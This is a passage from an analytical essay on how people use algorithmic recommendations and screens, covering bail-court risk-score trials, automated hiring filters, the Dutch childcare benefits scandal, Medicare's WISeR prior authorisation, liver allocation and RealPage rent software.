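The averages conceal a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

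| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel result matches what people would have scored by following the AI on a random 78% of reviews and using their own judgement on the rest (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 ≈ 69), so they showed no sign of knowing when the AI was wrong. In the bird task, people reached 90%, which no random mixture of 81% and 73% can produce, so they must have picked out many of the cases where the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That is plausible, but a difference between experiments can't establish it.

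The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, as in most official decisions, combinations of people and machines scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. Combinations scored 0.19 above the better one when people created something, such as a text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance.

An institution that must by law keep a human decision-maker may care more about the accuracy gained over people working alone than about the accuracy lost compared with using the machine alone, which it isn't allowed to do. For such an institution, the 2024 results are encouraging. They are less encouraging for the common assumption that adding a person to an accurate system makes it safer, because adding the person usually made the system less accurate on the outcomes these experiments measured.

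Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The run dated October 26, 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better performer by 0.35. The problem persists with language models, but it would be wrong to conclude that they have made it worse, because the margins of error on the two shortfalls, 0.23 in 2024 and 0.35 in 2026, overlap widely.

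Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have achieved alone. The pipeline may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments presumably used weaker models than institutions can buy now. Better models would put more tasks in the group where the AI is stronger alone, which is where human involvement reduced accuracy in the 2024 data.

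Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both produced a complete answer. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect. Both of the newer findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them. Still, it makes sense that dividing the work would help, because it reduces shared errors. An official who looks for facts missing from the file will repeat fewer of the system's mistakes than one who scores the same file again.

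### What happened in bail courts

Much of the case for following algorithms in bail decisions comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City and compared its choices with those of judges. They estimated that using the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

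Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if free, so the researchers began with defendants whom lenient judges had released. They used the model to choose which of them to jail, until the number in jail matched that of a stricter judge. The behaviour of everyone the model left free was already on record, and the model still did better than the stricter judges. But no judge in the study saw the model's predictions, so the simulation shows what a court might gain by replacing judges' predictions with the model's, not how judges would respond to its advice.

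In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult risk scores at sentencing. Dane County, Wisconsin, later ran a randomized trial to test how risk scores and a recommendation based on them affect bail decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant's risk from criminal history, the current charge and age. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which means release without payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, the court officer who decides on bail, saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings. Researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

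The advice changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But the share of defendants accused of new crimes was 28% with the scores and 27% without them, a difference well within chance. The scores also had no detectable effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

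Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail may have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could have improved few outcomes. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get a score from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report.

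Unlike override counts, the trial also provides evidence of what judges would have decided without the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. They could calculate the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
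|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail recommended and given | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The recommendation mostly changed which defendants were given cash bail, while the overall share stayed at about 25%.

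To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, and cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first kind is visible in court records. But because cases were assigned at random, the two groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Subtracting those who received a signature bond and did stay out of trouble leaves the people who got cash bail needlessly. The unknown share cancels out when the researchers compare the two groups, so they can estimate the difference in needless cash bail.

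The judges made about as many mistakes with the recommendations as without them. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it, but this comparison depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For new crime, the judge alone was clearly better than the formula if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data don't show which was better, and the formula wasn't clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. That result is weak evidence about current models, and the test left out everything else a judge might learn about a defendant.

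*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, also found little overall effect on decisions. It found suggestive evidence that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the formula rated as risky, so the small average effect may hide changes in opposite directions.

Angelova and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. A judge who prefers to release more people will override many recommendations to detain even if her predictions are good, so the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who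 released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the formula had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

Judges had detained some defendants whom the formula would release, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, they could take the pattern among judges who released almost everyone with low scores and extrapolate it to a judge who would release them all. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

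The result depends on misconduct being the only thing a bail judge may legally consider, as it is in this city. The researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crime or only violent crime, so judges' giving more weight to one of these than to the others would not explain the result.

The findings from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges acting without it imposed cash bail on about 25%. A stricter cut-off will produce more unnecessary cash bail even if the formula ranks defendants well. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only the ranking. The city had also developed its formula on local defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct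 well, whereas Dane County's did not. This better prediction probably explains more of the difference in findings than strictness does, but nobody has run the mid-Atlantic comparison on the Dane County data to check.

Other evidence suggests that the policy around a tool can matter more than the tool. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after adopting the assessment and related policies, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed several things at once and already had another risk tool, so these results can't be attributed to the assessment alone. Dyevre (2026) reviewed research across several disciplines in *Man and Machine* and concluded that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so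 far. Albright found a larger effect in Kentucky, at least for defendants near the cut-off.

### Too much deference or too many overrides

Bail judges reject more than half of all recommendations to detain, which gives little support to the claim that officials defer too much. But bail judges have more independence than most officials, and in these courts they can depart from a recommendation freely. The bail studies can't show how a benefits officer would behave if she had a target to meet and a form to fill in for every override.

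Officials' reasons for following advice support the claim better. In Kentucky, decisions changed even when a recommendation added no information about the defendant. Before elections, judges more often followed recommendations to detain, and misconduct barely changed. In both cases, officials gave weight to advice for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. This isn't always harmful, since a recommendation for leniency may correct judges who were jailing people out of caution, but the same pressure would lead officials to follow a bad recommendation as readily as a good one.

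The claim that officials override too much has stronger evidence, from the mid-Atlantic judges and from the experiments in which AI did better alone. But it applies only where the system is more accurate than the official, and the Dane County results show that an institution can't assume this. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that judges there should see the recommendation only for defendants with high scores and a warning flag for violence, and that even this would reduce mistakes by about one percentage point. In the group that saw the recommendation, agreement with the formula rose by the equivalent of about 53 cases, but the judges' decisions were not measurably better or worse. A modest benefit or harm among so few cases would be hard to detect.

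Banning all overrides in the mid-Atlantic city would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have discarded the decisions of the judges who did better than the formula. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges used relevant facts that the formula lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain a low-risk defendant after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

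It would be hard to let only the better judges override the formula, because they are difficult to identify. They were similar to the other judges in experience, demographics and political affiliation, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who belonged to the better 10%. A court could more easily tell every judge which facts the formula leaves out and which of those facts have helped to predict misconduct, though nobody has yet tested whether the weaker judges would use that information well.

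## Screening and blocking cases before a person sees them

The bail judges who improved on the formula could do so because they saw every defendant and were free to reject each recommendation. Gatekeeping removes that opportunity, because even a skilled official can't correct a system's mistakes about cases that never reach her.

### Filters, flags and rankings

A filter rejects cases outright. Some British employers begin their online applications with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, and the software turns away anyone who gives the wrong answer. *Key findings*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats this as enforcing a fixed rule rather than making a decision about a person. Other filters do evaluate the applicant, using software to calculate a score from a CV, written answers or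 a psychometric game and rejecting anyone who scores below a set minimum.

A flag sends a case to extra checks or an investigation, as happened to the woman whose disability claim went into a queue. People may not know that a system has flagged them.

A ranking can screen people out even though it only puts cases in order. Staff start at the top, and if they have time to read only 300 of 1,000 files, the other 700 applicants lose their chance. No rule excluded them, and staff might have read some of their files in a quieter week. This kind of screening is easy to miss because an employer that uses it can truthfully say that its software never turns anyone down.

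### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer and 1,000 of them are qualified. A filter passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the rest. Staff receive 2,600 applications, 800 from qualified applicants and 1,800 from others. The filter rejects the remaining 7,400 people, including 200 qualified applicants whom nobody at the employer will consider.

The employer can change this balance by moving the cut-off, the lowest score that passes. A lower cut-off lets in more applicants, both qualified and unqualified, so it reduces wrongful rejections but increases wrongful admissions. The middle row below shows the filter just described. The other rows show approximate results for the same scores with different cut-offs, assuming the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves of equal width.

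| Cut-off | Qualified who pass | Others who pass | Files for staff | Qualified people rejected unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 8% | 1,320 | 400 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 2,600 | 200 |
| Loose | 95% | 48% | 5,270 | 50 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the middle one gives staff 1,280 more files and keeps 200 more qualified people from being screened out, or about six extra files for each qualified person kept. Moving from the middle cut-off to the loose one adds another 2,670 files and keeps another 150 qualified people, or about 18 extra files for each. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, the employer would need a more accurate score.

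The best row depends on how much a wrongful rejection matters and to whom, which the arithmetic doesn't measure. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If the files such a company read included 800 qualified people, it could fill every post without noticing that the screen had wrongly rejected another 200. If it would otherwise have given all 1,000 qualified applicants an equal chance, those 200 would go from a one-in-ten chance of a job to none. But everyone who meets the conditions for benefits or medical cover is entitled to them, so a wrongful rejection there is a failure by the institution even if it has plenty of other applicants.

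### The missing outcomes

An employer checking whether its filter works will probably compare the scores of the people it hired with their performance. But it has no performance records for the 7,400 people the filter rejected. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for cases that an earlier decision let through.

This can hide a very bad filter. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants were qualified, not 1,000, and that the filter passed only 40% of them, along with 22.5% of the rest. Staff would again receive 800 qualified applicants and 1,800 others, but the filter would have rejected 1,200 qualified people instead of 200.

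Training a new filter on the old one's results can preserve such mistakes. If the old filter rejected almost everyone with a long gap in employment, the employer has few records of people with gaps who did well, so the training data contain little evidence that they can. An agency that trains a fraud flag on past investigations has a similar problem, because its records show fraud mainly in the kinds of cases it investigated.

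In the New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues could partly get around the problem by using the records of defendants whom lenient judges had released. An employer that applies one filter with one cut-off to every applicant has no comparable records, because nobody below the cut-off gets through.

It can get the missing evidence by opening a random sample of rejected files. In the original example, 200 of the 7,400 rejected applicants are qualified, so a random check of 500 files should find about 13 or 14 of them (500 × 200 / 7,400 ≈ 13.5). The count will usually fall between 7 and 20, giving an estimate of roughly 100 to 300 qualified people rejected. That range is wide, but it is narrow enough to identify the worse filter, where the same check would find about 81.

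An employer that checks rejected applications has to sample them at random. A check confined to those just below the cut-off would probably find more qualified people, but it would miss a fault that gives some good applicants very low scores. Staff should read the sampled files without seeing the scores, and mixed with files that passed, because otherwise they will expect to find no qualified applicants. Even a careful check shows only whether someone looks qualified on paper. To learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, the employer would have to hire some of them.

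### Unread applications in British recruitment

The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, that is, with so little human participation that the law treats the decisions as solely automated.

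Cursory human review mostly affects people with low scores. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose screen marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A manager can therefore consider one application carefully while the score alone decides another for the same job.

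Employers couldn't consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. Some of that reliance is inherent in the tools, which save time only if people read less. The ICO also doesn't accept that human involvement in designing the scores is enough, because the designers finish their work too early to change any particular candidate's result.

The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. The ICO didn't examine outcomes, so its findings can't be used to estimate how many good applicants these employers lost. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

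Employers that didn't believe they were making automated decisions had no reason to tell applicants about them. Most privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague to explain how the employer used applicants' information, and many employers hadn't fully checked their results for bias. An applicant who doesn't know that software settled her application can't easily challenge its assessment. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making such decisions, and all committed to act on its recommendations. Employers can either give every candidate real human consideration or accept that the decision is automated, tell candidates, and let them challenge it and ask for a human review.

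### Flags in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A wrongful flag, unlike a wrongful rejection, harms people the system sends forward. Suppose 200 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones, so 86% of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. This might be acceptable if an investigation means a quick look at some payslips, but not if the agency treats the flag as evidence of guilt.

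The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, began using a risk model in 2013 to select benefit applications for closer checks. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official had to review each high-risk application by hand, but wasn't told why the model had given it a high score. The official therefore couldn't tell what was supposed to be wrong with the application, or whether the model had relied on a poor reason.

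The tax administration stopped families' payments and, for years, demanded a whole year's benefit back over small failings such as a missing signature. Some parents faced debts of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. The state offered affected parents €30,000 each, and tens of thousands of parents have qualified for compensation. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In May 2018, the administration still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people.

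The model was only part of the cause. It helped determine which families went through this process, partly by nationality, but staff also investigated whole groups of parents, such as the customers of a particular childminding agency. People adopted the rule about full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Under that rule, parents who had forgotten to sign a form would have been ruined even if the model had picked out only genuine errors.

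### Prior authorisation in Medicare

An American programme called WISeR has much more explicit rules about human involvement. It operates within traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Medicare had seldom required *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. A technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. A doctor may treat a patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

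CMS has reasons for wanting to review these services first. Spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites evidence that earlier, narrower uses of prior authorisation had helped to cut spending significantly. CMS excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

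CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a vendor to have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds, but not before approving it. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient, and must explain any refusal in detail. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as she likes, ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, or provide the treatment anyway and appeal when Medicare denies the claim. A vendor can also dismiss a request without a clinician's review, and without considering medical need, if it has a defect such as an invalid patient number.

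Medicare's regional contractors still approve or deny every claim, but they must follow the vendor's determination. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the contractors have kept formal authority over these claims but lost real authority. GAO also found that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating the programme before it took effect.

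The vendors have a financial interest in refusing. Medicare pays its regional contractors for what their reviews cost, but WISeR's vendors receive a share of the spending that their refusals avert. A vendor gets nothing for a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting within 120 days or winning an appeal, so a wrongful refusal is profitable only if the doctor gives up. CMS also pays vendors less if they score poorly on quality, but the digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records, found that a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that increased its payable refusals by 20% and lost 10% of its pay rate as a result would still earn 8% more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). This calculation is not evidence that any vendor has acted on the incentive.

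### What WISeR has done so far

The head of Humata Health, the vendor in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. The figure covers only those cases, not all requests, and doesn't show how often the system fails to recognise that the data supports approval.

Refusals are common in some states. EFF's records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the vendor for Washington state, refused more than it approved. In Texas, vendors initially approved about 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If both percentages refer to the same requests, physicians approved about 58% of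 those that had not passed at first. Human review made a large difference there, but the first stage was a poor guide to which requests deserved refusal. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, often exceed 90%, though for a different mix of services.

Doctors have described refusals that contradict the patient's file. An Arizona doctor asked for approval of an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. A radiologist in Oklahoma recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the vendor refused the request because of numbness. Some doctors suspect that AI invented these details, but Humata's head said he hadn't heard of any such errors. If clinicians reviewed these refusals, as the rules require, they missed mistakes that a careful reading of the files would have exposed.

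The clearest failures are delays, which the requirement for a clinician does not prevent. University of Washington Medicine said that authorisations that once took one to three days were taking 15 to 20 (OPB, *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, 2026). One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six vendors between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In one, CMS told the New Jersey vendor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The vendors mostly blamed a rushed start, and two said they had since fixed most of their problems.

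These records come largely from the first months, and they don't establish how many patients lost care they needed or how much money the programme saves. When a request is refused, CMS doesn't know what the doctor would have billed, so it estimates the averted spending from the average cost of similar treatment in the region. This is the selective labels problem again, and here it affects how much the vendors earn. Delay can also create costs that don't appear in a calculation based on refusals. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care before approval for a back procedure arrived.

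Congress may still end the experiment. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, though the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Checks that keep the gains

A gate should be compared with what the institution would do without one. If the employer's staff can read only 2,600 of the 10,000 applications and choose them at random, they will find about 260 qualified people instead of the 800 who pass the filter. Reading all 10,000 at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, compared with about 220 for the files that pass. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring and improved staff retention. The regulator accepts that these tools can process large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. Consistency is useful even when the system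 is wrong, because a mistake that affects every similar case is easier to find and correct than the varied mistakes of many human readers.

Checking a random sample of rejected files would protect these gains better than asking a manager to approve every rejection. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 7,400 rejected files would take about 41 hours. In almost the same time, staff could spend five minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen rejected files and estimate how many qualified people the filter was rejecting. This would raise the number of files they read properly from 2,600 to 3,100, still less than a third of the total. The other rejections would remain automated, so a British employer would still have to tell applicants about the automation and offer a human review to those who asked for one.

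WISeR's clinician requirement puts human effort where a mistake harms the patient most. At the Texas rate, clinicians would need to review only the 38% of requests that didn't pass at first. To limit delays, a request could count as approved if the vendor hadn't answered within three days. Medicare would pay for some unnecessary treatment, but a vendor's backlog would no longer hold up a patient's request beyond three days. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, proposed broader automatic approval, telling CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

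CMS is also introducing exemptions for doctors whose requests are usually approved. A doctor who makes at least ten requests and gets 90% of them approved can skip the process for at least a year. During that time, the vendor can ask for records on at most ten of the doctor's claims. The exemption removes a lot of work, but ten claims is a small sample. If 10% of an exempt doctor's claims were unjustified, ten random checks would miss all of them about 35% of the time. The vendor also has a reason to keep doctors below 90%, since it can't earn anything from an exempt doctor's requests.

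Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they are a weak measure of how many there are. A clinic may have staff who can resubmit a request three times, while a rejected job applicant may not know there is anything to appeal. Counting successful appeals leaves out the people who gave up, and in WISeR the vendor is paid for those people's refusals. To find out how many of them had a good case, CMS could have clinicians with no share in the savings review a few hundred randomly chosen refusals from each vendor, appealed or not.

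## Coordinating people who are free to refuse

When a system screens out a case, nobody who could object sees it. But when it coordinates people, everyone involved can see its proposal and turn it down, as the doctor and the applicant could with their appointment in the benefits case. A coordinator with no power to command can still have great influence if each person does best by complying when the others do.

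### Why following a signal can pay

The game theorist Robert Aumann formalized this idea in 1974. A coordinator picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each person only their own part. The arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if nobody can gain by departing from their part while the others keep to theirs.

The game of Chicken is a standard example. Ana and Ben are driving towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or dare. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

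| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Ben yields, Ana prefers to dare (7 rather than 6), and if he dares, she prefers to yield (2 rather than 0). The same is true for Ben. There are two stable outcomes in which one dares and the other yields, but the drivers have no way of knowing who should do which.

Ana and Ben could also choose at random. If Ben dares with probability p, Ana expects 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p from yielding and 7(1 − p) = 7 − 7p from daring. She is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, Ana also dares with probability 1/3. In this *mixed equilibrium*, each driver expects 6 − 4/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

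Now suppose a traffic system picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and signals each driver privately. Each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is better than 14/3. It remains to check that Ana gains by obeying either signal:

- If her signal is "dare", she knows that Ben's is "yield", because the system never tells both to dare. Obeying gives her 7 and yielding would give her 6.
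- If her signal is "yield", Ben's is equally likely to be "yield" or "dare". Obeying gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring would give her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

The same holds for Ben, so both obey without any penalty for disobedience.

This depends on keeping the signals private. If Ana learned that both signals were "yield", she would dare and get 7. For the same reason, the system can recommend mutual yielding at most half the time. At that limit, with the rest split evenly between the other two outcomes, each driver averages 5.25. If the system recommended mutual yielding more often, a driver told to yield would do better by daring, because the other driver would be so likely to yield.

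*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes an experiment with similar private signals. Nine AI agents each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no signal, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The share of requests going to the more popular option was almost the same whether the agents saw the same number or different ones, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading choices better within each group. They made no difference to another model, Haiku, whose agents chose the same option every time.

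### What the designer chooses

Ben's obedience shows only that refusing would be worse for him, given what Ana does. If the system told Ana to dare and Ben to yield every time, she would get 7 and he would get 2, and he would still obey, because daring too would get him 0. Many arrangements are stable in this way, and the designer chooses among them by setting the system's objective. This gives the designer much of the real authority over who crosses first, even though Ben has full control of his own car.

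Since Ana and Ben are interchangeable in this game, even a designer who wants to treat them equally needs a *tie-breaking rule*. Over many crossings, a coin toss would give each of them the 7 about half the time. Alphabetical order would give it to Ana every time, and people could easily mistake that rule for a technical detail.

The system also needs data about what each outcome is worth to the drivers. Suppose Ben is late for work, so daring while Ana yields is worth 9 to him instead of 7. After a "yield" signal, he expects 4.5 from daring and 4 from obeying, so he dares. Without data showing that he is late, the system will send him "yield" signals that he disobeys. But asking drivers how urgent their journeys are gives all of them a reason to exaggerate.

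Finally, what the system must offer Ben depends on how easily he can leave. If he could take another road worth 3 to him, he wouldn't stay for a payoff of 2, and the system would have to offer him at least 3 on average. But if switching roads lowers his payoff by 2, leaving is worth only 1, and the system can go back to giving him 2. An operator can therefore impose worse terms on people by making it harder to leave, without giving them an order.

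### Offering livers to patients

In 2018 the UK began matching livers from deceased donors to adult patients nationally instead of regionally, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a page from NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation. A formula uses facts about the donor and each patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score, which compares the patient's expected survival over the next five years with and without the transplant. The scheme offers the liver to a named patient with a high score. The patient's clinicians may decline, for instance if they think the organ is a poor fit, and the liver then goes to someone else.

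A hospital can't normally decline an offer for the named patient and give the liver to another of its own patients. NHS Blood and Transplant relaxed this rule early in the pandemic, according to its 90-month monitoring report. From March 27, 2020, hospitals could consider a liver for any of their patients, and named-patient offers resumed on July 9. Under the normal rule, a hospital gains little by refusing a suitable liver, and taking part gives it access to livers from the whole country. But the right to refuse is narrow, and it doesn't help a patient whose score is too low to bring an offer.

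The five-year window can change which patient comes first. Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and four with it, while a younger patient would live three years without it and at least five with it. Within the window, the older patient gains three years and the younger one gains two, so the older patient comes first. If the younger patient could expect to live another thirty years with a new liver, a score based on lifetime survival would reverse the order. Predictions over decades are much less reliable, and the older patient is closer to death, which are both reasons to keep the window short. But the choice of window is a judgement about whose life-years to count, and clinicians can't change it by declining individual offers.

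Other choices also affect patients' order on the list. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on October 4, 2022, a patient could have moved up or down with no change in their health. Some rules apply before the score does. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), when surgeons can split a liver between two people, the left lobe goes first to centres with children and small adults waiting. If a liver from a child donor doesn't go to a high-priority patient, the local centre may choose which of its own waiting children or small adults receives it.

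In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients survived longer after joining the list. These results compare the periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may explain part of them. The scheme has also raised concerns, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients to contribute to a review of whether it should continue in its current form. The policy in force since October 2025 still allocates livers through the scheme.

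### Recommending rents to competing landlords

While the liver scheme coordinates hospitals that broadly share an aim, RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who are supposed to compete with one another. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used confidential data from rival landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to use the software to align their rents.

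A landlord can always charge a rent other than the one recommended, and game theory suggests that many would want to. If each landlord earns more by undercutting whatever the others charge, no private signal can sustain high rents in a one-off game, because each landlord would earn more by ignoring a "high rent" signal. But real landlords set rents repeatedly and can respond to each other's cuts. Landlords who expect neighbouring buildings to become more expensive can also raise their own rents without losing as many tenants, and data from those buildings would make that expectation more reliable.

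The government alleged that the software's design also pushed rents up. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Property managers could accept recommendations in bulk, but had to give a business reason for each one they rejected. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with a rejection could take it to the manager's superior.

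RealPage counted a rent recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. The government alleged that, by that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

The narrow measure can miss a large effect. Suppose a landlord plans to charge $1,900, sees a recommendation of $2,000 and settles on $1,960. RealPage would count a rejection, although the landlord moved 60% of the way to the recommendation. The wider measures can overstate the effect, because a landlord who would have charged $1,960 anyway is also within 5% of the recommendation. None of these figures shows what rents would have been without the software.

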